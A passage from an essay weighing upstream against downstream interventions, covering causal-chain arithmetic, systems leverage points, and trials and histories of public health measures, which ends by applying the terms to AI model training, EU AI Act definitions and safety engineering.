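Something similar may have happened when the Australian government raised the tax on "alcopops", which are ready-mixed drinks made with spirits, particularly to get young women to drink less. *Systems change for the social determinants of health* (Carey and Crammond, 2015) reports that people drank more of other alcoholic drinks instead, and that alcohol-related violence didn't change. It also quotes a warning that nobody can tell how much of the change in drinking came from the tax, because the financial crisis, new marketing and a government campaign against binge drinking came at around the same time.

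If a tax stops people from buying 100 alcopops and they buy 60 other drinks of the same strength instead, the tax has prevented 40 drinks. If they switch to stronger drinks, it may do harm. A tax on the alcohol in every drink would leave them less to switch to. Carey and Crammond recommend policies that adjust as people respond. They imagine a government giving private schools more money when public schools do well and less when public schools do badly, so that supporters of private schools would have a reason to want good public ones. The equivalent for alcohol might be a tax that rises on whichever drinks people switch to.

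Substitution can also be a reason to go further upstream. If social position is a fundamental cause of illness, as Link and Phelan argue, new routes from poverty to illness will replace the ones that doctors close. Like many downstream measures, the alcopops tax closed one route and left others open.

A harm can also outlast its cause. An advertisement may persuade a teenager to try cigarettes, but by forty he smokes because he is addicted. Banning the advertisement won't make him stop, though it may keep his children from starting.

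How far upstream a cause is has little to do with whether anyone can change it. No one can change a patient's age, but governments change taxes every year. Ross and Kendler note that restricting the marketing and sale of alcohol does more to reduce alcoholism than treating individuals does. They also argue that an upstream cause can offer one place to act instead of many. Tobacco smoke contains several carcinogens that damage cells in various ways, so getting people to stop smoking is simpler than finding a remedy for each kind of damage.

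The remaining premise is about time. Suppose a harm affects 1,000 people a year. A treatment could prevent 200 cases a year starting now, while an upstream reform could prevent 500 a year but would take 15 years to take effect. After 20 years, the treatment would have prevented 4,000 cases and the reform 2,500. The totals would be equal after 25 years, at 5,000 each, and after 40 years the reform would be ahead by 12,500 to 8,000. The treatment is the better choice if the harm is likely to disappear within 20 years for some other reason, but the reform is much better if the harm will last for generations. Even then, the reform does nothing for anyone harmed in the first 15 years.

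### The arithmetic of a causal chain

Even if all four premises are true, a cause at the far end of a chain may account for only a small part of the harm. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 car crashes a year, low pay accounts for half of the second jobs people take, second jobs for half of the tired driving, and tired driving for half of the crashes.

If nobody drove tired, there would be 500 fewer crashes. If nobody had a second job, tired driving would fall by half, preventing 250 crashes. If nobody had low pay, second jobs would fall by half and tired driving by a quarter, preventing 125. Removing low pay, the first cause in the chain, would therefore prevent 12.5 percent of the crashes (½ × ½ × ½), compared with 50 percent for removing tired driving, the last.

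But low pay probably causes other harms besides car crashes. If it contributes to eight harms in all, each of the same size and through a chain like this one, ending low pay prevents 8 × 125 = 1,000 cases, twice as many as ending tired driving. With four harms, the two are equal at 500 cases each. With fewer than four, ending tired driving prevents more cases.

The break-even point depends heavily on the strength of the links. If each cause in a chain accounts for a share *p* of what follows it, removing the first of three causes prevents *p*³ of each harm, and removing the last prevents *p* of one harm. Both prevent the same total harm when the first cause contributes to 1/*p*² harms.

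| Share each link accounts for | Prevented by removing the first cause | Prevented by removing the last cause | Harms needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 80% | 1.6 |

The case for going upstream is strong when the first cause contributes to many harms and the causal links between them are strong. If the links are weak, the first cause must contribute to a very large number of harms for the case to be as strong.

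The calculation leaves a lot out. Tired people also make mistakes at work and at home. If ending tiredness would halve three harms instead of one, low pay would have to contribute to twelve to match it. On the other hand, low pay might cause crashes by a second route, for example because people can't afford new tyres. If low pay contributed to every harm by a second route of the same size, affecting different people, it would need to contribute to only two.

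Removing a cause completely is also unrealistic. A wage rise that ended a tenth of low pay would prevent about 100 cases across the eight harms, while a campaign that ended a fifth of tired driving would prevent 100 crashes. Which is the better use of money depends on what they cost, and higher wages would also benefit people in ways unrelated to accidents.

### Whether causes form a line

The arithmetic treats causes as a chain in which each one leads to the next. Krieger had attacked this way of thinking in a 2008 article, and she wanted people in public health to stop using the words "proximal" and "distal." Frakt's *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm* quotes the article at length.

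Part of Krieger's objection was historical. As Ross and Kendler tell it, anatomists used "proximal" and "distal" for distance within the body, so that the elbow is more proximal than the wrist. Scientists then applied the words to time. Ideas from physics, where some forces weaken with distance, encouraged people to assume that a closer cause is also a stronger one. Krieger thought the words now mix up distance, time and strength. A distant cause can be strong, as when a decision in Washington determines whether someone thousands of miles away gets to see a doctor.

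She also argued that causes at different levels exist at the same time. A cigarette is burning leaf that carries carcinogens into the lungs, and it is also a profitable product that companies advertise and governments tax. People who call the smoke proximal and the company distal separate causes that belong together. She preferred to talk about "levels, pathways, and power".

Ross and Kendler agree with much of this but want to keep the words. They think the remedy is to state each time whether "proximal" refers to causes, time or something else. They doubt that "levels" is any clearer, since many philosophers consider it even vaguer. They also show that using the words can correct the common assumption that social causes always come first and biological ones later. That assumption holds for cholera, where poverty exposes people to dirty water and the water infects them, but not in the stomach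 cancer example, where diet and genes act side by side.

The order can even be reversed. Some studies suggest that parents' genes affect the kind of home they create, for instance how often they take their children to museums, and that the home then affects how far the children get in school. The researchers looked at gene variants that the parents had not passed on, which couldn't have acted through the children's own biology. Here the social cause is the proximal one, and changing the home could override the genes' influence.

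Krieger's cigarette example shows that tobacco companies aren't remote from the smoke in a person's lungs. But things that exist at the same time can still have a causal order. For example, a company's advertising can lead someone to start smoking.

Frakt makes a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that causes, unlike water in a river, can run in both directions. Income affects where people live, and where they live affects their income, for example because some neighbourhoods are far from good jobs. When two things cause each other, neither is further upstream, and someone who wants to know where to act has to study the loop.

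### Where to stop

In a 1998 lecture, the epidemiologist Tony McMichael warned his colleagues that they had become "prisoners of the proximate" and advised them to "look upstream more often". Epi Monitor's *SER Keynoter Challenges Epidemiologists to Seek a Fuller Understanding of Disease Causation* (1998) reports his complaint that epidemiologists studied the immediate causes of disease and neglected what lay behind them. He said they looked for these causes in individuals, treated a population as a mere collection of individuals, and paid too little attention to how risk builds up over a person's life. He also objected that they studied only the past and present, when society needed help to foresee the effects of large social and environmental changes.

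McMichael didn't say how far upstream to look. Advertising leads people to smoke, companies advertise to make a profit, and investors and company law encourage them to seek profit. Every cause has an earlier cause, and tracing them back never leads to a final one that a health department could change.

Kenneth Rothman, a leading epidemiologist, and his colleagues objected in the same year that this was too much to ask of their profession. *From Silent Spring to the Threat of a Four-Degree World*, a chapter about McMichael's career, describes the dispute. They called all poverty unacceptable but asked whether ending it was really a public health programme and how epidemiologists were supposed to do it. They sympathised with those who preferred "a comparatively simple problem, such as the causes of cancer". Ross and Kendler cite them for the view that measures get less efficient further upstream.

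McMichael agreed that epidemiologists couldn't end poverty, but he didn't want to leave it to economists or any other single profession. The chapter adds that epidemiologists can at least tell policymakers whether poverty is a major or minor cause of a disease. This seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement, because someone can study how poverty causes heart disease without being responsible for reducing poverty.

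A reasonable rule for choosing where to act is to stop going upstream when another step back would prevent less harm for the same effort. In the town with the tired drivers, suppose that second jobs contribute to three harms of 1,000 cases each, low pay contributes to eight such harms, and a campaign against any of the causes costs the same. The chances of success are invented.

| Cause | Cases prevented if the campaign succeeds | Chance of success | Cases prevented on average |
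|---|---|---|---|
| Tired driving | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Second jobs | 750 | 50% | 375 |
| Low pay | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The best place to act is in the middle of the chain. If the chance of ending low pay rose to 40 percent, it would be worth going all the way back to the start and acting there. The best place depends partly on who is acting, because a national parliament is much more likely to succeed in raising wages than a town's road safety officer.

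Norman Daniels, Bruce Kennedy and Ichiro Kawachi wanted people concerned with health to focus less on medical care and more on education, poverty and political equality. A reply in Boston Review supports those goals for their own sake, but argues that telling Americans they will live longer is unlikely to persuade them to accept higher taxes on the rich.

The essay also warns that the attempt could backfire. Americans support Medicare, the health programme for older people, more strongly than Medicaid, which they see as a programme for the poor. If they come to see health care in general as a way to redistribute income, they may support it less. The evidence for this is weak, since the two programmes differ in other ways and nearly everyone expects to grow old. But if the essay is right, an upstream campaign can make downstream measures harder to pass, a drawback that the table leaves out.

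### A tobacco tax and a vaccine

"Upstream" describes where a measure acts in some order, while "leverage" describes how much the system changes for a given push. People often treat the two as the same. Carey and Crammond found that Meadows's list of leverage points does "not map neatly" onto the distinction between upstream and downstream. In their view, how people intervene in a system can matter much more than where they do.

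In public health, a tobacco tax counts as upstream in several of the five senses, because it reaches every smoker, acts before anyone falls ill, and affects cigarette companies' sales. But a tax rate is a number, and Meadows ranks numbers as the weakest of her twelve places to intervene. Raising the tax doesn't change the companies' goals or give anyone else a say in the rules. It may still do a great deal of good. If a country has a million smokers and a higher tax makes 5 percent of them quit, 50,000 people stop smoking.

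Even the low rank is open to question, because taxes appear at several places on the list. Meadows also used pollution taxes as an example of strengthening a balancing loop, which ranks eighth. Carey and Crammond describe taxes that favour the wealthy as rules, which rank fifth.

A vaccine acts close to the disease, inside the body of a person who might otherwise get infected, and does nothing about the crowded housing or poor working conditions that help the infection spread. Yet it can end an epidemic. If each patient would normally infect three others, and a perfect vaccine protects 60 percent of the population, each patient infects 1.2 others and the epidemic keeps growing. At 70 percent, each patient infects 0.9 others and the epidemic dies out.

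Vaccinating an extra 10 percent of the population therefore has high leverage, but only near the threshold. Going from 10 to 20 percent coverage would slow the epidemic without stopping it. A vaccine that only halved each person's chance of infection also wouldn't stop the epidemic, because each patient would still infect 1.5 others after everyone had taken it. Carey and Crammond class flu shots as a balancing loop, and say it fails if too few people get the shot or the shot works poorly. One could also say that the vaccine weakens a reinforcing loop, since it reduces the number of people each patient infects. That would move it up a place on Meadows's list.

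The tetanus vaccine acts just before infection, at the same point in the chain of causes as a vaccine that stops a disease from spreading between people. But people catch tetanus from bacteria in soil and dirt, not from each other, so vaccinating one person doesn't protect anyone else and can't help end an epidemic. The other vaccine has more leverage because it interrupts a feedback loop in which each infection leads to more, not because it acts further from the disease.

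A measure can be upstream and still have little leverage by any standard. Reports on health inequality often ask government departments to work together more closely. This is upstream in the sense that it changes how the government operates. But Carey and Crammond, citing a review they wrote with a colleague, say that such efforts usually "wash out", because the departments adapt to the new arrangement and go back to working as before.

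### Two versions of Meadows's list for public health

Researchers have adapted Meadows's list for public health in two main ways. The Intervention Level Framework, which Johnston, Matteson and Finegood published in 2014 for work on obesity, groups her twelve leverage points into five levels. From strongest to weakest, these are paradigm, goals, system structure, feedback and delays, and structural elements. System structure covers self-organisation, rules and information, while structural elements cover physical structure, buffers and numbers. *The ENCOMPASS framework*, a guide to evaluating public health programmes, gives as an example of a paradigm the belief that everyone, now and in future, should be able to get healthy food. Its example of a goal is food prices that include the cost of pollution.

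Carey and Crammond used both this framework and Meadows's original list to classify nearly 170 recommendations from five major reports on health inequality. Four of the reports were British or European reviews published after 1990. They left out a sixth report, by a World Health Organization commission, because it addressed the whole world, and a recommendation such as good schooling for young children might need a small adjustment in one country and a change of paradigm in another.

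A recommendation could count at more than one level. The weakest level, structural elements, came up 122 times, compared with 60 for system structure and 44 for feedback loops. Few recommendations would have changed the rules, and none involved self-organisation. The later reports did contain more recommendations aimed at paradigms and fewer aimed at numbers. Many asked for better data on inequality, which Carey and Crammond thought would achieve little unless the data reached people who had to act on it.

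Their results depend a lot on how they classified the measures. Although Meadows lists standards under numbers, they put a standard for a minimum income under paradigms because a government would have to change its paradigm before adopting it. This classifies the measure by what it requires rather than by what it changes. They also used a recommendation for good childcare and early education as an example of a paradigm, which is second on Meadows's list. They used the same recommendation, with some extra wording about reaching disadvantaged families, as an example of a buffer, which is eleventh.

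Bolton, Whelan and colleagues (2022) thought that five levels lost too much of Meadows's detail. Their paper, *The Public Health 12 framework*, keeps all twelve of her leverage points and rewrites her definitions for people who work in public health. For instance, they defined a number as "one isolated, existing part of the system" that someone increases or decreases. They took their examples from projects to prevent childhood obesity in 31 communities in Victoria, Australia.

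| Place on the list | Example from Victoria |
|---|---|
| Numbers (12) | A brochure about local physical activities, and a sign on a fridge showing the sugar in soft drinks |
| Physical structure (10) | Drinking fountains in towns that had no free public water |
| Balancing loops (8) | A health service's café that sells only healthy food |
| Information (6) | Communities see measurements of their own children's height and weight |
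| Rules (5) | A water-only policy in junior basketball |
| Goals (3) | A health service commits itself to keeping people well, where it used to focus on treating illness |
| Paradigms (2) | A water authority tries to provide water that people want to drink, as well as water that is safe |

The definitions took 25 meetings of about two hours each and are still open to argument. For example, the café and the basketball league both restrict what people can buy or drink, but one is classed as a balancing loop and the other as a rule. The sign on the fridge gives people information but is classed as a number. It is also hard to see why the water authority's new goal ranks above the health service's.

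Bolton and colleagues found no real example of transcending paradigms, so they invented one in which a community responds to fires, floods and a pandemic with a single plan for its land and food. *A complexity-informed in-depth case study into the sustainability and impact* applied the framework to a youth dance group and also reported little under transcending paradigms, since the group hadn't tried to change the systems around it.

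Bolton and colleagues suggest that communities use the framework to look for levels where they have planned nothing, which could help them notice options they had missed. *Systems Thinking as a Framework for Analyzing Commercial Determinants of Health* says that most public health measures act on the visible elements of a system, which is often the least effective place to intervene. But Bolton and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the levels, and Carey and Crammond classified recommendations, not results. Neither study compared the health effects of measures at different levels, so a town that has drinking fountains but no plan to change the system's paradigm may have no reason to add one.

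## What trials and reviews show about upstream measures

Advocates of upstream public health tend to claim that upstream measures improve health more than downstream ones, cost less, and narrow the health gap between rich and poor. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a free clinic in a poor district might narrow the gap at great expense, while a cheap law might improve everyone's health without narrowing the gap.

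### Cash for low-income adults

Income is one of the few distal causes of illness that a researcher can change directly, by giving people money. In one American trial, 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month, a difference of $34,200 per person over the three years. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment greatly reduced stress and made it easier for people to afford food, but these gains soon faded. Recipients used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more. Their physical health didn't improve, either by their own account or on clinical measures such as blood tests. Their mental health was no better after the first year, and their children were no healthier.

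Small sample sizes don't explain most of these null results. In their September 2024 analysis, Miller and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 0.02 standard deviations in an overall index of physical health, equivalent to 0.3 points on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15. The participants also had plenty of room to benefit, since 29 percent had no health insurance at the start and 27 percent had skipped care because of its cost. Experts the researchers surveyed had expected larger gains in self-reported health.

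Deaths are an exception, because so few people in this age group die within three years that the results are compatible with anything up to a 79 percent fall in mortality. The trial also provides little evidence about older people or about the effects of a higher income over thirty years.

Miller and colleagues conclude that organisations trying to improve the health of people like these may do better with health insurance, cheaper drugs or help seeing a doctor than with cash. They add that cash may still do more for people's lives overall, because recipients can spend it on whatever they value most.

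There is good evidence that insurance saves lives. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) reports what happened after the US tax authority sent letters to 3.9 million randomly chosen households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. Some people got insurance because of the letters. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was about one fewer death for every 1,648 who were sent a letter. The cash trial could not have detected an effect that small, so the two studies don't show that insurance prevents more deaths than cash.

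### Cash from birth

The Baby's First Years trial started earlier in life. In 2018 and 2019 it recruited 1,000 mothers in four American metropolitan areas shortly after they gave birth, all with incomes below the federal poverty line. Of these, 400 chosen at random received $333 a month, which raised the average family's income by about 18 percent, and the other 600 received $20 a month. The payments continued until shortly after the children turned six.

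Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, found that monthly cash transfers had no significant effect on any of seven outcomes chosen in advance, including vocabulary, behaviour and brain activity, when the children were about four. The researchers had predicted the direction of six of the effects, but only two of those estimates were in the predicted direction. Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health*, found no improvement in the mothers' anxiety, depression or weight, or in the children's weight or general health.

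Mothers who got the larger payment spent more money on books and toys and more time reading to their children. But they didn't report less hardship or stress, which are two of the main ways poverty is thought to damage health. As in the example of low pay and car crashes, an upstream cause has little effect on the final outcome if the links between them are weak.

The trial had enough families to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. More families dropped out of the low-payment group, though adjusting for this made little difference to the results. The pandemic may also have hidden a benefit, because in 2021 these mothers were eligible for about $15,000 in tax credits and relief payments, nearly four times the larger payment's annual total. Noble and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the payment's effect on the money and time parents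 spent on their children was similar before, during and after the pandemic.

*Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers* (Raffington, Willems and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent result, based on the children's saliva. The study used DunedinPACE, which estimates how fast a body is ageing from chemical marks on its DNA. Among 735 four-year-olds, those in the high-payment group were ageing 0.17 standard deviations more slowly. In adults, a slower pace predicts less disease and a longer life, so this could be an early sign of better health.

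This result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested two main measures, DunedinPACE and a DNA marker of cognition, in both children and mothers. If cash had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 14 percent. Mothers showed no effect, and the children's marker of cognition moved, if anything, in the wrong direction. The children's DunedinPACE scores were also not significantly related to their weight, general health or test results. A paper on the trial's main outcomes at ages four and six is under review.

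Cash transfers have helped more in poorer countries. Knight (2026), writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, reports a meta-analysis of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the programmes improved ten of thirteen outcomes, including food security, psychological wellbeing and children's height for their age. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* found small gains in children's cognition and language there, and larger gains in cognition where the payments were a larger share of income. Cash probably helps more in poorer countries partly because families without enough to eat can improve their health by spending it on food.

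Some upstream measures have improved health in the United States without raising incomes. *Neighborhoods, Obesity, and Diabetes* (Ludwig, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 2011) followed up a trial of 4,498 women who lived in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods in the 1990s. The government offered a random group of them rent vouchers that they could use only in areas with little poverty. Ten to fifteen years later, extreme obesity and blood sugar in the diabetic range were each three to five percentage points less common in this group than among women who were offered no voucher. A three-year study might have missed this benefit. The trial can't show which features of the new neighbourhoods helped, and about half of the women offered these vouchers never used them.

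### Clean water and the fall in city deaths

Clean water is the standard historical example of a successful structural measure. American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years in the early twentieth century, so researchers can compare cities that had started with those that hadn't yet. Cutler and Miller (2004) did this for 13 cities in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*. According to PRB, a population research organisation, the paper's 2005 version credited clean water with about half of the 30 percent fall in urban death rates between 1900 and 1940, and with three-quarters of the fall in infant deaths.

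Anderson, Charles and Rees disagreed in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022). They studied 25 cities over the same period, also looked at sewage treatment and rules on bacteria in milk, and concluded that none of these measures contributed much to the fall in total or infant mortality.

Both sides accept that filtered water reduced typhoid. But typhoid caused only about 2 percent of American deaths in 1900, and Cutler and Miller attribute half of a 30 percent fall in the death rate, or 15 percent, to clean water. For their estimate to be right, clean water must also have prevented many deaths from other diseases. This is plausible for infant diarrhoea, and some sanitary engineers at the time thought clean water prevented several other deaths for each death from typhoid. It is hard to check because death rates were also falling in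 cities that hadn't yet treated their water, so the answer depends on which cities a researcher includes and on what would have happened there without treatment.

Cutler and Miller have since published an *Erratum* correcting errors in how they calculated clean water's share of the decline, so the figures of a half and three-quarters are no longer reliable. Clean water certainly saved lives, but researchers still dispute how many.

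### The McKeown debate

The physician Thomas McKeown made a similar argument about England and Wales much earlier. Deaths from tuberculosis had been falling for about a century before doctors had a drug that could cure it, and other infectious diseases had also declined before there was an effective treatment or vaccine. He concluded that medicine had played only a small part. Sanitation could explain the fall in diseases that spread through water and food, but not in those that spread through the air, so his main explanation was rising living standards, above all better food.

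John McKinlay, who popularised the river story, and his wife Sonja tested McKeown's claim about medicine on American data in 1977. According to Kindig (2020), they found that five infectious diseases, including polio and diphtheria, declined after a vaccine or drug arrived, but those declines accounted for only about 3.5 percent of the fall in total mortality between 1900 and 1973.

The historian Simon Szreter agreed that medicine had done little to reduce deaths in Britain before the twentieth century, but he did not accept that better food was the main reason they fell. *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline* (1988) noted that McKeown had reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other causes. The conclusion also depended on tuberculosis figures, which were unreliable because Victorian doctors often confused one lung disease with another. Recorded deaths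 from bronchitis and pneumonia rose while those from tuberculosis fell. Szreter gave more credit to local governments, which built sewers, supplied clean water, and regulated housing and food. He argued that economic growth had made the crowded industrial towns deadlier until their councils acted.

McKeown and Szreter both put the main cause of falling death rates upstream of medicine. McKeown's account implies that economic growth will bring most of the fall in a poor country's death rate, whereas Szreter's implies that growth may make cities more dangerous unless the government taxes the proceeds to pay for pipes and inspectors. Szreter's account fits the history of industrial towns better, but neither could measure how much each cause contributed.

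The debate also provides little evidence about medicine today. Kindig used to teach two estimates together. One attributed about 10 percent of preventable deaths to medical care, and the other credited it with 50 percent of the improvement in certain causes of death between 1960 and 2000. Both could be right, because they measure different things. In 2020, the McKinlays told Kindig that if the coronavirus followed the course of earlier infections, vaccines would have little effect on its overall decline. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022) estimated from a simulation that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease within a year.

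### Whether prevention pays for itself

The evidence on cost appears to conflict. *Return on Investment of Public Health Interventions* (Masters, Anwar and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 52 studies from rich countries and found a median return of 14.3 to 1, or $14.30 in benefits for each dollar spent, after covering that dollar. The median was 27.2 for national programmes and 4.1 for local ones. *Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein, 2008) examined cost-effectiveness studies published between 2000 and 2005, with 279 estimates for preventive measures and 1,221 for treatments. Fewer than one in five of the preventive measures saved money, about the same share as for treatments.

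Both findings can be right because they are based on different measures. Suppose a health department spends $1 million on a programme that prevents $600,000 of medical treatment and gives people a total of ten extra years of healthy life. Its net cost is $400,000, or $40,000 per healthy year, so it doesn't save money. But if a healthy year is worth $100,000, the total benefit is $1.6 million, or $1.60 for each dollar spent. Cohen and colleagues would classify the programme as adding to medical costs, although it may be an excellent use of the money. Masters and colleagues included studies whose methods would show a positive return.

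Cutler and Miller's estimates for clean water show the same contrast. They put the cost at about $500 for each year of life saved and the return to society at more than 23 to 1. So by their figures, clean water didn't pay for itself in the narrow sense but was an extraordinary bargain. (Both figures depend on the disputed estimate of how many deaths clean water prevented.)

The two reviews also covered different measures. Many in Cohen and colleagues' review were clinical, such as screening and preventive drugs. Screening all 65-year-olds for diabetes, for example, costs far more than screening only those with high blood pressure, and most of the extra people tested don't have diabetes. Masters and colleagues' review included more measures such as vaccination programmes and laws, which can protect many people at a low cost per person.

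The returns in Masters and colleagues' review are probably higher than future programmes would achieve, because researchers and health departments are more eager to publish successes than failures. The studies also valued benefits in different ways, and returns ranged from a large loss on flu vaccination for healthy workers to 221 to 1 for controlling lead paint. Returns did not rise steadily as measures moved further upstream. Measures aimed at wider social conditions had a median return of about 6 to 1, compared with more than 30 to 1 for health protection measures, which include vaccines.

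Upstream measures are often good value, but they usually don't reduce what a health service spends. Even when a measure pays for itself overall, the savings may go to someone other than whoever paid for it. When a city pays to remove lead paint, for example, much of the benefit goes to schools, employers and the children.

### Who benefits most

A measure can help everybody and still widen the gap between rich and poor, as the cancer test did in the earlier example. In another invented example, 300 of every 1,000 poor people and 100 of every 1,000 rich people smoke. A price rise leads 10 percent of poor smokers and 5 percent of rich smokers to quit. An advertising campaign persuades 3 percent of poor smokers and 12 percent of rich smokers to quit.

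| | Poor smokers per 1,000 | Rich smokers per 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| After the price rise | 270 | 95 | 175 |
| After the campaign | 291 | 88 | 203 |

Real measures often follow this pattern. Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues (2013), in *What Types of Interventions Generate Inequalities?*, found 12 systematic reviews that compared effects on richer and poorer groups. There was some evidence that media campaigns widened the gap and that tobacco pricing and free resources narrowed it. But workplace smoking bans also seemed to widen the gap, even though they change people's working conditions. One possible reason is that offices adopted strict bans sooner than building sites and bars did. The review's main weakness is its limited evidence, because most studies of health measures don't report results separately for rich and poor.

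*Are Interventions to Promote Healthy Eating Equally Effective for All?* (McGill, Anwar and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 36 studies. Combining taxes on unhealthy food with subsidies for healthy food consistently narrowed the gap between richer and poorer people, while all four studies of dietary counselling suggested that counselling would widen it. Several of the price studies were simulations, so their results partly reflect the researchers' assumptions about how poorer shoppers respond to prices.

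In *The Effects of Public Health Policies on Health Inequalities in High-Income Countries*, Thomson, Hillier-Brown and colleagues (2018) covered more kinds of policy and found more mixed results. They drew on 29 systematic reviews containing 150 relevant studies, many of low quality. Food subsidies for poor families and vaccination programmes narrowed health inequalities. Low-emission zones and 20-mile-an-hour speed limits seemed to widen them, even though people don't have to seek out the benefit. Where a city puts such a zone may matter more than how far upstream the measure is, because a zone in a rich district mostly protects the people who live there.

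These comparisons also leave out what taxes cost people who keep smoking. In the example, the price rise narrows the gap in smoking, but the 270 poor people who still smoke have less money for everything else.

England is one of the few countries that have tried to reduce health inequality with many upstream measures at once. From about 1999 to 2010, it introduced a national minimum wage and spent more on poor neighbourhoods, early childhood services and health care. Barr, Higgerson and Whitehead (2017), in *Investigating the Impact of the English Health Inequalities Strategy*, compared life expectancy in the most deprived fifth of local authorities with the rest of England. The gap was growing before the strategy, shrank while it was in force and grew again afterwards. By 2012, the gap was about 1.2 years smaller for men, and 0.6 years smaller for women, than it would have been if the earlier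 trend had continued. The timing suggests that the strategy helped, but the economy was also growing for most of those years, and nobody can tell which part of the strategy made a difference.

### Lifestyle drift

Governments that set out to deal with the social causes of illness often end up giving people advice. Popay, Whitehead and Hunter (2010) call this "lifestyle drift" in *Injustice Is Killing People on a Large Scale*, where England's strategy is one of their concerns. A government report might state that low pay and bad housing make people ill, but the government then hands the problem to its health department, which has no power over wages or rents. The department needs results before the next election, so it funds what it can run and count, such as cooking classes and help to quit smoking. Advice also meets less opposition than a tax, as Frieden pointed out.

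Drift isn't always a failure, because some services for individuals do narrow gaps. *Assessing the Impact of Smoking Cessation Services on Reducing Health Inequalities in England* (Bauld, Judge and Platt, 2007) found that 52.6 percent of the smokers who used the services in poor areas had quit after four weeks, compared with 57.9 percent elsewhere. But the services treated 16.7 percent of smokers in poor areas and only 13.4 percent elsewhere, so 8.8 percent of all smokers in poor areas quit, compared with 7.8 percent elsewhere. The services narrowed the gap because the health service deliberately tried to reach poor smokers. Many of the quitters probably started smoking again later, and the services did not address why more people smoke in poor areas.

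Drift can also come from a preference for good evidence. A cooking class is much easier to test in a trial than a national housing policy. A department that funds only measures supported by trials will tend to choose the cooking class, even if the housing policy would do more good.

### Why randomised trials suit some upstream measures badly

A randomised trial gives a measure to some people and not to others who are otherwise alike. This is often impossible for laws and national policies. A country has one minimum wage and one set of company laws, so there is no second group for comparison. Researchers could assign a policy to some states or cities at random, but politicians rarely agree to this.

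A small trial can also miss effects that appear only when everyone gets the measure. Giving 1,000 people scattered among millions an extra $1,000 a month won't lead landlords to raise rents or employers to offer better pay to keep staff, but giving it to every poor adult in a country might. Higher rents would make the payments improve health less than the trial suggests, while better pay would make them improve it more. People may also treat a payment that stops after three years differently from one they can rely on for life. Gibson, Hearty and Craig (2020), in *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, found that nobody had studied the health effects of a true basic income, which is both universal and unconditional, so they reviewed programmes that resembled one.

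Upstream measures are also hard to test when the outcomes are rare or take a long time to appear. Suppose one in 1,000 young adults dies each year, and a measure halves that rate. In a trial that gives the measure to 1,000 people and follows them for three years, the expected number of deaths falls from three to one and a half, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A trial can measure blood pressure instead, but the benefit of an upstream measure may come through many small improvements decades later.

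The usual alternative is to compare places that adopted a measure at different times, as the clean water studies did. These comparisons can cover whole cities over forty years, but places that act early may differ in other ways from those that act late, and careful researchers can get very different answers from similar records.

Some structural measures do suit randomised trials. In Philadelphia, Branas, South and colleagues divided 541 derelict lots into groups and randomly chose which groups to clean up and plant with grass and trees, and which to leave alone. They reported in *Citywide Cluster Randomized Trial to Restore Blighted Vacant Land* (2018) that in neighbourhoods below the poverty line, gun violence fell by 29 percent around the restored lots. They could randomise the measure because a city has thousands of such lots and can't clean them all up at once. A government that is introducing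 a policy in stages could likewise choose at random which towns go first.

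## The case for placing upstream at AI model training

Machine learning researchers use the phrase "downstream tasks" for the specific jobs they adapt a general model to do, such as translating letters or sorting complaints. The phrase became common in the late 2010s, when researchers largely stopped building a new model for every task and began adapting one model to many. It implies that training the general model is upstream, but only in the order of work. Someone can use the phrase without believing that harm starts in training.

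Other industries already used "upstream" and "downstream" for the order of production. In the oil business, drilling is upstream and petrol stations are downstream. Programmers call the original version of a shared program upstream and the copies that others adapt downstream. When the original developers fix a fault, everyone who updates their copy gets the fix. Much of the attraction of working upstream on AI is that fixes could spread in the same way.

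European law also uses the term "downstream". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the official definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses "provider" for an organisation that develops an AI system. According to Dastra's *Downstream provider*, a downstream provider is one whose system has an AI model built into it, even if the same company trained the model. Google is therefore a downstream provider when it puts its own model into its own chatbot. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model usually stays downstream as well. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under guidance from July 2025, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it is then responsible only for the modification.

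### Two kinds of safety work

McDermid and colleagues divide safety by stage of production. Upstream safety deals with a model's general capabilities, while downstream safety deals with a product in the setting where it is used. Downstream safety comes from an engineering tradition that began around 1950 with space flight and weapons.

A downstream engineer starts with a hazard, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose, and looks for every fault that could lead to it, down to a single sticking valve. She then designs the pump so that no single fault can cause the hazard. An upstream developer starts with what a model is able to do. Google DeepMind, for example, set thresholds for its models' abilities in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. McDermid and colleagues point out that none of these abilities is a hazard in the engineer's sense. A model that can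 acquire computers and run copies of itself might use them to do serious damage or for something harmless, such as drawing pictures.

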